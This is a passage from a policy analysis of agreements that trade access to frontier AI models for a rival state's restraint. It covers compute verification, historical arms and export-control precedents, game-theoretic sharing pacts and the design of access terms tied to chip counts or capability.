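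Another way to check how a recipient is using its chips is to attach devices that sample the data passing between them and compare it with what the recipient says it was running. The most thorough version would require redesigning the hardware around the chips. The remaining option is to measure power use, heat and similar signals. If the chips draw more power than the declared work needs, or the work takes suspiciously long, the recipient may be running something else. Inspectors could also rerun random parts of a declared job on their own machines and check whether the results match.

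Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent all three methods until research and infrastructure progress substantially. This is their judgement, informed by 18 expert interviews, because many of the devices have not been built and tested.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that ideal on-chip monitoring, which would resist a competent state afraid of being caught, would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions could be ready in months. They think fitting it to existing chips could take another one or two years. A three-year agreement signed today might therefore end before the best monitoring was in place. Until that monitoring is ready, their draft relies on inspectors with continuous access, who can have chips switched off if they cannot verify what the chips are doing.

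Measurements from outside the chip will always be somewhat imprecise, but that may be acceptable. If monitoring left 10% of the work at declared sites unexplained, the recipient in the illustrative case could secretly use the equivalent of 10,000 chips, or 30,000 chip-years over the agreement. Even if efficiency tripled every year, this would equal only about 237,000 chip-years at signing-day efficiency, less than half the amount needed for a dangerous model.

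Identifying research is harder than measuring total compute use. Patterns in power draw may show whether chips are training a model or running one, but Baker and colleagues consider this information too coarse to verify rules about particular kinds of development. Sorting by power draw would also misclassify some research, because a research agent running on the recipient's chips is doing inference, just like a chatbot answering customers. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that existing models are not doing prohibited research.

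Hosted access helps somewhat, because the provider sees the code and results that the recipient sends to the hosted agents. The provider could use them to estimate how many experiments those agents run. But a recipient could hide an experiment by planning it with its own model.

The more a measurement reveals about research, the more reluctant the recipient will be to allow it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) describes an ideal scheme as one that shows compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets. It adds that a scheme suitable for traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets. In *AI Verification* (2026), Harack is optimistic that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing secrets.

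One candidate is Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets two parties run an agreed test on encrypted data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic, but Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions.

Reports from cloud companies would cover rented chips that inspectors in the recipient's country never see. A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long. It may not know who is behind a shell company, and billed chip-hours do not show whether the customer did research. It also sees only its own chips, so a customer can hide its total use by dividing its work among several companies.

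Larger leases from operators that do not cooperate are a greater concern than small leases. A recipient would need about 90 leases just below the US licensing threshold of 758 H100-equivalents to add 67,000 chips, and that many would be hard to arrange quietly.

### Limits that change as methods improve

The MIRI draft also bans training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest allowed without monitoring, would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24.

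The same limits would allow more capable models if training methods improved. If efficiency tripled each year, then after three years 16 chips could do the training work that first took about 430. The treaty's technical body would therefore test models trained within the limits to see what a given amount of compute could produce, and it could propose lower thresholds. In an emergency, its head could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Either the United States or China could veto the change. A bargain that copied this procedure would let the recipient block a tighter limit on itself.

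Scher and colleagues do not think revision is enough, so their draft also restricts algorithmic research. The technical body would ban or closely supervise work that made general-purpose AI much cheaper to train, allowed training across scattered sites, or made AI chips more efficient. They argue that if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, inspectors would have to find clusters a third as large each year. At that rate, they expect any tolerable monitoring system to last only a few years.

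To enforce the research rules, states would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers in total, a small enough number to make such monitoring conceivable. But they admit that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape notice while working on a different approach to AI.

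An agreement that trades access for restraint would not stop the rest of the world from improving its training methods, so monitoring would have to cover ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first, because tracking new chips and watching known ones depend less on cluster size. If methods became three times as efficient each year, then after three years a hidden site with 10,000 chips could do training that would have taken 270,000 chips at the start, and the site would be no easier to find.

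### An estimate too wide to use

The upper bound of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is about 5.5 times the lower bound. The illustrative recipient declares 100,000 chips. If a provider's estimate of its undeclared chips were equally uncertain, for example 20,000 to 110,000, the recipient's total would be between 120,000 and 210,000.

Suppose the agreement ties access to that total. The recipient keeps the newest model as long as it has fewer than 167,000 chips, the number that would let it build a dangerous model within three years using the methods known at signing. Over those three years, it would have 360,000 chip-years at the lower bound and 630,000 at the upper bound, and it needs 500,000 to build the dangerous model. The midpoint, 165,000 chips, is just below the limit.

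The provider therefore has no usable figure. If it uses the lower bound, it might give its best model to a recipient that has already passed the limit, and if it uses the upper bound, it might cut off one that has kept its promise. The recipient could cite the same published estimate to dispute either decision, and it would have reason to hide chips if declaring them meant losing access.

Inspecting declared sites could narrow this range mainly by raising the lower bound. If inspectors found 30,000 undeclared chips there, the lower bound would rise to 130,000, but the upper bound would still be 210,000. If they found none, the missing chips might be elsewhere. Only evidence about the rest of the country, or about how many chips entered it, could lower the upper bound much.

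Serial numbers might provide some of that evidence by narrowing Epoch AI's estimate that investigators detect 10% to 80% of smuggling. Suppose inspectors found 1,000 smuggled chips and could match 250 of them to known cases. If the 1,000 chips were a random sample, the detection rate would be between about 22% and 28%, reducing this source of uncertainty from a factor of eight to about 1.3. The sample would probably not be random, since careful smugglers would keep their chips away from declared sites, but even a rough figure would be better than a comparison with tax evasion.

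Inspection would help more if inspectors could also verify how the declared chips were used. A recipient that could not use those chips for a prohibited project would need 167,000 hidden chips, instead of 67,000, to build the dangerous model in three years. Every value in the provider's range would then be safe, though the range would be no narrower. With efficiency tripling each year, however, about 21,000 hidden chips would be enough. That is close to the bottom of the provider's range, and few enough to fit in a concealed site of a size that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out.

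## Earlier limits that technology overtook

Governments have tried before to limit a quantity that becomes more useful as technology improves. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran limited the centrifuges that enrich uranium. In the 1990s, US export controls limited the speed of computers that companies could sell abroad without a licence, and in January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule limited how much AI computing power most countries could import. The people who wrote these limits knew machines would improve and allowed for it in different ways.

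### Iran's centrifuges

A centrifuge spins uranium gas to raise its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium enriched to 3–5% and weapons need about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. The negotiators therefore focused on breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb if it abandoned the limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says they aimed for at least one year.

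A simple formula shows what they had to control:

breakout time = *W* ÷ (*n* × *s*)

Here *n* is the number of centrifuges, and *s* is the work each can do in a year, in separative work units (SWU). *W* is the work needed to turn the uranium Iran already has into a bomb's worth of material. The agreement's limits affected all three. *Annex I*, the agreement's nuclear section, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), allowed Iran to enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, all of them IR-1s, its basic model. For 15 years, Iran could keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%. A larger or more enriched stock would have reduced *W*.

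An IR-1 produces about 1 SWU a year, so the permitted machines could produce about 5,000 SWU a year. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016), the 12-month breakout estimate was based on this capacity and the 300 kg stock. The table uses the institute's figures for newer machines to show why limiting only the number of machines would have failed. It assumes that breakout time falls in proportion to the rise in output, which the institute warns may make breakout time look too short.

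| Centrifuge | SWU per year | Machines that match 5,060 IR-1s | Breakout time with 5,060 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | about 1 | 5,060 | 12 months |
| IR-2m | 3.7 | about 1,370 | 3.2 months |
| IR-4 | 3.8 | about 1,330 | 3.2 months |
| IR-6 | 6.5 (estimated) | about 780 | 1.8 months |
| IR-8 | 13 (estimated, before any test with uranium) | about 390 | 4 weeks |

The 12-month estimate also assumed that Iran would not reinstall the IR-2m machines it had stored. The institute thought Iran would probably use them in a breakout, which would shorten the time to seven months. By the same proportional reasoning, about 1,000 of the stored machines would be enough.

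The agreement also limited research, because Iran could otherwise have perfected the IR-8 while obeying the cap on IR-1s, then installed it when the cap expired or when it chose to break out. For ten years, Iran could test only four advanced centrifuge types with uranium, in small numbers and without accumulating enriched uranium. It could run a single IR-5, for instance, and up to ten IR-4s connected in a cascade. It could model new designs on computers, but to build a prototype for testing within those ten years, it needed approval from the Joint Commission, which oversaw the agreement.

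These rules slowed research but did not stop it. The institute noted that the text did not seem to prevent Iran from making the IR-4 spin faster, which would raise its output. From the end of year eight, Iran could also make up to 200 IR-6s and 200 IR-8s a year, at first without their rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Analysis* warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" once the initial limits ended.

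Breakout time would have fallen even if Iran had obeyed every limit. In years 11 to 13, Iran planned to replace its IR-1s with 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines. Adding one full cascade each of IR-6s and IR-8s would have brought total output to about 14,600 SWU a year, roughly three times the original amount, and cut breakout time to about four months. After year 13, IR-2m and IR-4 machines seemed to face no limit. Iran spoke of reaching 100,000 SWU a year, which would cut breakout time to less than three weeks on the same proportional estimate.

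The plan for years 11 to 13 did tie the number of machines to their measured performance. If inspectors found that an IR-4 produced 3.6 SWU a year or less, Iran could install 3,500. At 5 SWU or more, it could install 2,500. Between those values, the number fell in proportion as output rose, so Iran could have installed 2,800 machines at 4.5 SWU each. Iran would adjust the number every eight months if the measurements changed. This limited total output to about 12,500 SWU a year only if each machine produced no more than 5 SWU. At 6 SWU each, 2,500 machines would have produced 15,000, and the institute thought Iran could exploit the ambiguity.

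Nobody found out whether this adjustment would work, because the United States withdrew in May 2018 and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2023, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, told Congress that Iran could make one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, compared with about 12 months in 2018. The time fell partly because Iran had better centrifuges and partly because it had accumulated uranium enriched to 60%, a level that takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

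The agreement therefore combined a fixed cap, scheduled increases and, for three later years, a number tied to measured output. The fixed cap kept breakout time at about a year while Iran observed the cap. The schedule was weaker because it would have cut breakout time to four months with everyone's consent. Other expiry dates would have made this change harder to manage. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* set its own provisions to end ten years after the agreement's adoption, including the channel through which other countries approved sensitive exports to Iran. That channel would have closed just before Iran began to expand.

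### Supercomputer thresholds

The United States controlled exports of fast computers because they can help design weapons and manage battles. It rated each computer in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a licence for exports above a threshold. From 1996 the threshold depended on the destination. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India, were in a more restricted "tier 3".

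*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, lists the successive thresholds. The 1992 and 1994 figures predate the tiers, and the later ones apply to civilian buyers in tier 3.

| Year of announcement | Threshold (MTOPS) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7× |
| 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7× |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8× |
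| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6× |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4× |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0× |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2× |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year, but the procedure for changing it was too slow to keep up with computers. After 1997, Congress required the president to justify any increase in a report, and exporters had to keep notifying the government of sales below the new level for six months after that. If ordinary computers double in speed every year, they become about 40% faster in six months. The changes announced in July 1999 took effect on 1 February 2000, the same day the Clinton administration announced the next increase.

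Faster ordinary chips were the main reason for the increases. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a review by Congress's audit office, explains that officials expected mass-market computers with eight processors to reach 26,000 MTOPS by early 2001. They considered it impossible to control machines sold in such numbers, so they set the threshold slightly higher, at 28,000. The increase to 190,000 reportedly followed the same logic, since a popular server design with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would reach that speed. By 2004, a new desktop computer could exceed 7,000 MTOPS, the level at which a civilian buyer in China had needed a licence eight years earlier.

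So in practice the threshold was tied to a forecast of what the market would sell, although the law presented it as a fixed number. GAO objected that this basis had little to do with danger. A study for the Defense and Commerce departments had identified 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, 47 of them between 20,000 and 28,000. The president's report on the August 2000 increase discussed only 22 applications and did not assess how any of them would affect national security. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO made a similar criticism of the increase to 190,000 MTOPS.

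Raising the threshold could help the United States keep the fastest machines for itself, but raising it also released machines that were already good enough for serious military work. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced US fighter, on a 958-MTOPS Cray supercomputer, which was too slow to be covered even by the 1994 threshold.

Buyers could also connect ordinary computers into a cluster. By May 1999, people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the threshold that the government set 15 months later. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said in an analysis that ignoring clusters led to "a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, told GAO that the skills to build clusters existed worldwide but running them was harder. Without a vendor's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate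 problems and move the data by hand. A research agent could now do much of that work.

Officials also cited foreign supply, but this reason was less convincing at first. GAO's 1998 testimony *Export Controls* found that subsidiaries of US companies dominated the overseas market and that tier 3 countries could not freely obtain machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. The argument was stronger by 2006, when officials justified a new control level partly by pointing to Chinese clusters built from commodity parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers.

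Enforcing the controls was also a problem. A Russian nuclear weapons centre obtained 16 IBM computers despite US refusals to license such sales, and it took two years of negotiations to get them moved. In January 2002, a Commerce official said that about 700 checks on exported computers were overdue, including some on machines too slow to need control any longer.

Reviewers also lost confidence in the unit, MTOPS. GAO found that it depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how fast data moved through the machine. By 2001, GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had all called for abolishing it, but they disagreed about what should come next. CSIS thought no technical measure could work and wanted to end the controls.

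The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced a new measure, Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies a machine's peak speed by 0.9 if the machine uses vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 if it doesn't. Machines needed a licence above 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, which meant about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second for vector machines and 2.5 trillion for others.

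This concentrated the controls on specialised machines, which officials thought mattered most and could still control. But it also removed most of the remaining controls. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reported that all but one of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002 could now go to countries such as China without a licence. GAO could not establish why officials had chosen 0.75 over other levels. Officials later raised the new threshold too, with reports to Congress in 2011 and 2016.

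The 2006 formula would also measure AI chips poorly. It left out low-precision operations because cheap multimedia processors performed them easily, but AI training now relies on them. An agreement that ties its terms to a measured quantity therefore needs a way to change the unit of measurement as well as the threshold.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the world's AI should run "on American rails" without moving critical technology abroad. The rule left a small group of close allies mostly unrestricted, kept strict controls on China and other arms-embargoed countries, and set limits for all other countries.

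It expressed these limits as total processing performance, the measure that the 2026 rule on rented chips also uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that officials would normally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation and then refuse them. Most countries had 790 million units for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. Faster chips used up more of the allocation, so it would have covered only about 22,000 B200s, each of which counts as roughly 2.25 H100s.

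The rule set looser limits for trusted companies. A company based outside the close allies could apply for a larger allowance that rose every quarter, to about 320,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a company based in an allied country could place up to 7% of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one country outside that group. A company that owned a million H100-equivalents could therefore place 70,000 there, or 140,000 if it doubled its total.

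The rule set a fixed allocation for countries, a scheduled allowance for some companies, and a share tied to total capacity for others. It also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, notes that regulators could adjust the compute threshold for these models.

None of the chip limits adjusted for better algorithms. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the 50,000 H100s in a country's allocation could do the work of 1.35 million after three years. But the rule never ran long enough to test this. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule. Officials said the rule would hold back American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

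Winter-Levy (2024), in *The AI Export Dilemma*, had already reported the fear that restricted countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, and expected the incoming administration to reconsider any decision the outgoing one made late in its term. Harithas (2025) of CSIS described the rule as a sweeping framework that decided who could import chips, how many, where, and with what security. To keep such a system, a government would have had to defend many separate restrictions against countries and companies with reasons to oppose them.

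### How far the comparison holds

Technology clearly overtook only the supercomputer thresholds. Donald Trump abandoned both the Iran agreement and the Diffusion Rule before anyone could test their provisions for better machines. The Iran case is still useful because its breakout formula also applies to the illustrative recipient. With the methods known at signing, the recipient would need 500,000 chip-years to produce a dangerous model, which would take five years on its 100,000 chips.

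For uranium, *W* depends on the stock already enriched and on physics. A better centrifuge does the work faster but does not reduce it. In AI, better methods reduce *W* itself, even for chips that inspectors have already counted.

Iran also had to build new machines to gain most of the improvement shown in the centrifuge table, and inspectors could watch for that. They were to monitor the production of rotor tubes and bellows, two essential parts, for 20 years. The agreement could allow computer modelling because a design did not affect breakout time until Iran built it. AI research has no similar stage at which inspectors could step in, because a better training method can be used as soon as the code works.

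Prohibited work is also easier to recognize with uranium than with computing. Enrichment above 3.67% broke the agreement whatever reason Iran gave, and inspectors could measure it. A chip running a prohibited experiment may look much like one doing permitted work. Inspectors can also account for uranium from the ore onwards, and Iran could ship any surplus abroad or dilute it. The nearest equivalent in AI is the answers a recipient has collected from a shared model. Like stockpiled uranium, they reduce the work that remains, but the recipient can copy them, so handing them over would do little to show that it no longer had them.

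The supercomputer controls are a closer match for AI compute, because computers have many uses and buyers can combine slower ones. Their history suggests that a limit should count all the chips a recipient can connect, including graphics cards below the top class. In 2000, however, the parts for a cluster were on sale almost everywhere, whereas only a few companies can now make the best AI chips. A provider today therefore has a better chance of limiting the number of machines than officials had then, but less chance of knowing what each machine will be able to do in three years.

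Iran's agreement also had a procedure for inspecting suspected secret sites, but that procedure would be hard to copy. If Iran and the inspectors could not settle a request for access within 14 days, the Joint Commission had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to comply. Five of the commission's eight members could decide, so Iran had no veto. An agreement between two parties has no such majority unless they give outsiders a vote. The delay of up to 24 days would also be a bigger problem for chips than for uranium. Enriched uranium leaves particles that inspectors can detect long after the uranium is gone, but a recipient could use the time to empty a server hall and leave little evidence of how it had used the chips.

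## Fixed terms or terms tied to measured compute

No court enforces an agreement that trades access for restraint. The recipient can restart its own research and the provider can stop sharing, so the agreement lasts only while both prefer to keep it. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) built a mathematical model to find out when both sides would.

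### A pact that enforces itself

The model has two players, a leader and a laggard. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and the leader starts at least one unit ahead. In every period, each player decides whether to pay for research, which has some chance of producing one new unit. Research can also cause an accident that harms both players. The player who is ahead then decides how many of its extra units to share, if any.

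A unit is worth twice as much to a player who has it alone. Any new unit may also be a breakthrough Stafford and Trager call transformative AI, which benefits whoever finds it first and harms the other player in every later period. Neither player knows in advance how many units the breakthrough will take.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research, and the leader hands over one older unit of knowledge each time it discovers a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either player breaks these rules, both race from then on. The leader gains because it is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard gains a growing stock of knowledge without doing research. Both also suffer fewer accidents.

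The pact holds only if neither player would do better by racing, which depends on the gap between them. In one worked case, the pact holds at a gap of exactly two units. At one unit, the laggard has a good enough chance of overtaking the leader that it prefers to race. At three or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when the stakes of the breakthrough are high and ordinary advances are valuable enough that the laggard would do research however far behind it was. High stakes matter because they make the leader willing to share in order to remove even a small risk of losing. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1 in the same case, the leader would not share at any gap. If ordinary advances are worth little, by contrast, a large enough gap always prevents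 a race, because the laggard either accepts the pact or gives up.

The pact can also hold without verification. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, although it can't use its discoveries openly and an accident would expose it. It still prefers to comply for some parameter values, such as when the breakthrough is probably far off. In another version, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, so the leader owes it one unit at regular intervals. This pact also holds for some parameter values. But each version hides only one player's actions. For other values, the laggard would gain from secret research, so the leader refuses to sign.

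Stafford and Trager conclude that real agreements will often need some way to detect large-scale cheating, which they expect hiring and purchases to reveal. That is less reassuring if the recipient uses AI research agents instead of hiring new staff.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and the treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology. They argue that this promise was essential to persuading those states to join. But they also report that one historian denies the United States was committed to such a trade, and that some studies find states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek weapons. Security guarantees mattered too, so the spread of the treaty is only modest evidence that sharing technology leads states to show restraint.

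### When the gap narrows

The model leaves out the main risk of sharing research agents, which is that they could speed up the laggard's own research. In the model, the laggard's chance of making a discovery in each period stays the same however much knowledge it has received.

If it did, the laggard would have a better chance of winning a race and would accept the pact only at a larger gap. The leader would also have more to fear from a race, so it might keep sharing at a larger gap than before. The range of workable gaps would then move up, and a gap of two that was large enough when the states signed could become too small.

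Better methods can narrow the gap even if neither player breaches the pact. Each time the recipient learns from a published paper something the provider already knew, the gap falls by one unit. In the worked case, one unit is enough to make the recipient prefer a race. The provider could restore the gap by keeping its next discovery to itself, but that counts as cheating under the pact and also starts the race. If both players gain the same new method at the same time, the gap does not change.

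This is a reason to let the terms change with the recipient's position. It doesn't settle what the terms should be tied to, because the gap in the model is a gap in knowledge, and a chip count measures that gap only indirectly.

### What the provider can take back

Stafford and Trager also ask whether the leader could pay the laggard to stay out. Payment sometimes works, but it can fail where sharing knowledge would succeed. A paid laggard learns nothing, so the gap grows until the leader no longer fears a race and stops paying. Foreseeing this, the laggard starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying even earlier, so the deal can collapse before it begins.

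Hosted access resembles payment in that the recipient benefits from the model without learning how it works, and its own research falls further behind if it keeps its promise. Stafford and Trager mention this form of compensation in a footnote but do not analyse it. If the comparison holds, the provider's power to cut off access makes the provider's promise harder to believe, because a recipient that has fallen far behind can no longer threaten much in return.

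With hosted access, the provider can slow the model, replace it with an older one, or stop it within minutes, but the recipient keeps the answers, code and data already obtained. Once the weights are transferred, the provider can only withhold the next version. The transferred model's advantage still fades as open models improve. They would match Opus 5.5 in about six months at the recent frontier rate, but would need more than two years at the slower rate before December 2025.

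The illustrative recipient shows how quickly a provider would have to act. Assume the worst case, in which the recipient starts the prohibited project on the day of signing and uses the hosted model for it undetected. Methods do not otherwise improve. As before, a dangerous model takes 450,000 chip-years of experiments and a final training run of 50,000, which the recipient's 100,000 chips could complete in five years alone. A year with Opus 5.5 does the work of 3.9 years of experiments planned by GLM 5.3. If the provider ends access after *a* years, while the experiments are still going on, the recipient finishes after:

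5 − 2.9*a* years

Every month of access therefore brings the dangerous model nearly three months closer. To keep that model out of reach for the three years of the agreement, the provider has to end access within about eight months. If the provider had transferred the weights, it could not end access then.

Notice periods make this harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* by Finke (2026) recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an agreement that caps training compute. Four months is also the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built so far. If an outsider began building one to catch up, a member that gave notice straight away would be free of the cap in time to stay ahead. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives the usual argument for long notice, which is that it discourages sudden opportunism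 while still letting a state leave.

In this bargain, four months' notice before the model is shut off would be worth almost a year to a cheating recipient. The provider would have to decide to withdraw as early as about four months after signing. It would do better if the agreement required long notice to end the restraint but none to suspend hosted access. A recipient could fairly object that it would stay bound for months after losing the access it had bargained for.

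### Fixed terms, with and without an end date

In the simplest agreement, the provider promises access to its newest model for as long as the recipient keeps its own promise. The recipient can plan around that access, nobody has to count chips to decide what the recipient gets, and the provider can't use a disputed measurement to get out of the deal. A long horizon also helps enforcement, because a state that cheats has more future benefits to lose. But Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that the same horizon makes states bargain harder over the terms, since they expect to live with them for longer. This may make an open-ended agreement harder to reach.

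The main fault of fixed terms is that they stay the same while the conditions they depend on change. The newest model gets better at research, training methods improve, and the recipient's stock of chips may grow. The recipient also has a reason to buy chips, because the shared model makes each one more productive and buying more doesn't reduce its access. A separate cap on chips would remove that incentive, but the provider would then need to find undeclared chips.

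Short terms let the parties reconsider. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist who studies treaty design, has long argued that an end date can make a commitment more credible. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019) gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. The dispute would have been very hard to settle in a permanent agreement, but every party could accept quotas that lasted a few years. Later agreements changed the quotas, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983.

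The example suits a recipient that expects to catch up. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* similarly argues that a state whose power is rising gives something up if it accepts terms that are hard to leave, because it could negotiate better ones later.

Koremenos tests the wider argument that states prefer a limited duration when they are very unsure how an agreement will turn out, and finds strong support for it in 234 randomly chosen agreements from 1925 to 2004. Few subjects are as uncertain as AI progress. The NPT also followed this pattern, starting with a 25-year term that its members extended indefinitely in 1995, after they had seen how the treaty worked.

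However, renegotiation is useful only if the parties learn something between agreements. In *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, Koremenos (2001) shows that renegotiation loses value when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties can't tell what effect the agreement had. A provider would have this problem at every renewal, since any improvement in the recipient's models could come from the shared agents, published methods, smuggled chips or good researchers.

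Treaty practice is also far too slow for a provider sharing its newest model with the illustrative recipient, because that provider has only eight months. About half of security treaties have a limited duration, averaging five years, according to figures from Koremenos cited in *Chapter 1 Excerpt for Networked Nonproliferation*. Finke likewise recommends an initial term of five years, with a possible two-year extension, during which a new organisation would work out when states could safely loosen the limits. A term that long may suit an agreement that restrains everyone.

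Terms of a few months would mean almost constant negotiation, which is expensive. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states are less willing to limit an agreement's duration when negotiating is expensive. A new government may not want to renew at all. *Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt) studies how the threat of being voted out affects what governments sign in the first place.

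A known end date also lets the recipient plan when to look harmless. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to lapse could spend the preceding months preparing to expand. The recipient could likewise save its best research ideas and delay visible chip purchases until just after a renewal. The provider would also be tempted to demand unrelated concessions each time the recipient's access was about to expire.

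### A schedule agreed in advance

A schedule changes the terms on dates set at signing. The recipient might get an older model for two years and the newest one in the third, or get each model a fixed time after launch. Nobody has to measure the recipient's compute or reopen the talks, and both sides can easily tell whether the provider has delivered. Stafford and Trager use a schedule for the same reason when the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries.

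The drawback of a fixed schedule is that it relies on a forecast, and the leader's actual pace of discovery can differ. Suppose the leader has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period and owes one unit every three periods. It has a 22% chance of discovering nothing before the first delivery, in which case the delivery would shrink a gap of two units to one. It has a 35% chance of making two or three discoveries, which would widen the gap. Even a schedule that roughly matches the average pace therefore leaves the gap unchanged less than half the time. Stafford and Trager accept that a scheduled pact always has some chance of collapsing.

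Delivering the best model last gives the recipient a reason to comply until it arrives. But the provider then gains most by leaving the agreement just before that delivery, and the recipient by leaving soon after it, particularly if the delivery consists of weights.

### Terms tied to measured compute

Under tied terms, the recipient's access falls as its stock of chips rises. This addresses the weakness of fixed terms, because a recipient that buys chips loses research help. The provider also doesn't need to predict how many chips the recipient will acquire.

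The chip limit has to account for how much the shared model would help the recipient. Without that help, a recipient would need 167,000 chips to build a dangerous model in three years. With Opus 5.5, the project would take about 165,000 chip-years, or 55,000 chips over three years. With the older Opus 4.8, it would take 366,000 chip-years, or about 122,000 chips. A careful provider would therefore offer Opus 5.5, its newest model, only to recipients with fewer than 55,000 chips, and Opus 4.8 to those with up to 122,000. The illustrative recipient, with 100,000 chips, would never qualify for Opus 5.5.

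Tied terms work if the recipient declares the compute it has. Suppose it obtains another 50,000 chips at the start. If it declares them, it loses the older model and needs 40 months to build the dangerous one, which is longer than the agreement lasts. If it hides them, it keeps the older model and needs only 29 months. The better the terms protect the provider against declared chips, the more the recipient gains by hiding them. As with Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, the range of the provider's estimate may also be too wide to show whether the recipient is over a limit.

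If each extra 1,000 chips slightly lowered the number of agents the recipient could run, the recipient would gain less from hiding one more batch than it would near a sharp limit. Small measurement errors would also harm the recipient less. But the total reward for hiding 50,000 chips might still be large.

Like fixed terms, terms tied to measured compute also don't adjust when better methods let the recipient do more with the same chips. If efficiency triples while the recipient's stock stays at 100,000 chips, its access does not change.

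### Terms tied to effective compute or research ability

To account for better methods, the provider could multiply the recipient's chips by an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. This comes closest to measuring what the recipient can build. If efficiency triples each year, 100,000 chips do the work of 122,000 after about two months, and the recipient would then lose the older model.

Nobody can reliably measure one laboratory's efficiency, especially if the laboratory keeps its methods secret. The recipient would keep the older model for five months at Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, but for only one month at Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold. The recipient would have a strong reason to hide its improvements and stop publishing, which would make the estimate less accurate. The provider would have a reason to choose a high rate.

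Tests of research ability avoid the need to estimate a growth rate. The provider could set the recipient's researchers and models tasks like those in TasteVal and reduce access as their scores rose. Finke sees an advantage in limits based on what AI systems can do, because such limits would target the danger itself instead of a proxy and might never need loosening. But no definition of a capability level holds up against someone trying to cheat. A recipient could easily do badly on purpose, and its best researchers might not take the test.

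The provider could instead test its own model against the best open ones before each release. The recipient can't distort that comparison, and it comes close to measuring uplift. If the recipient has 100,000 chips and methods haven't changed, the shared model is safe below the factor of 1.8 calculated earlier. If it secretly has 150,000 chips, the safe factor falls to about 1.1, which leaves almost nothing worth sharing. So testing reduces the provider's need for a good chip count but doesn't remove it.

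### The same recipient under all five designs

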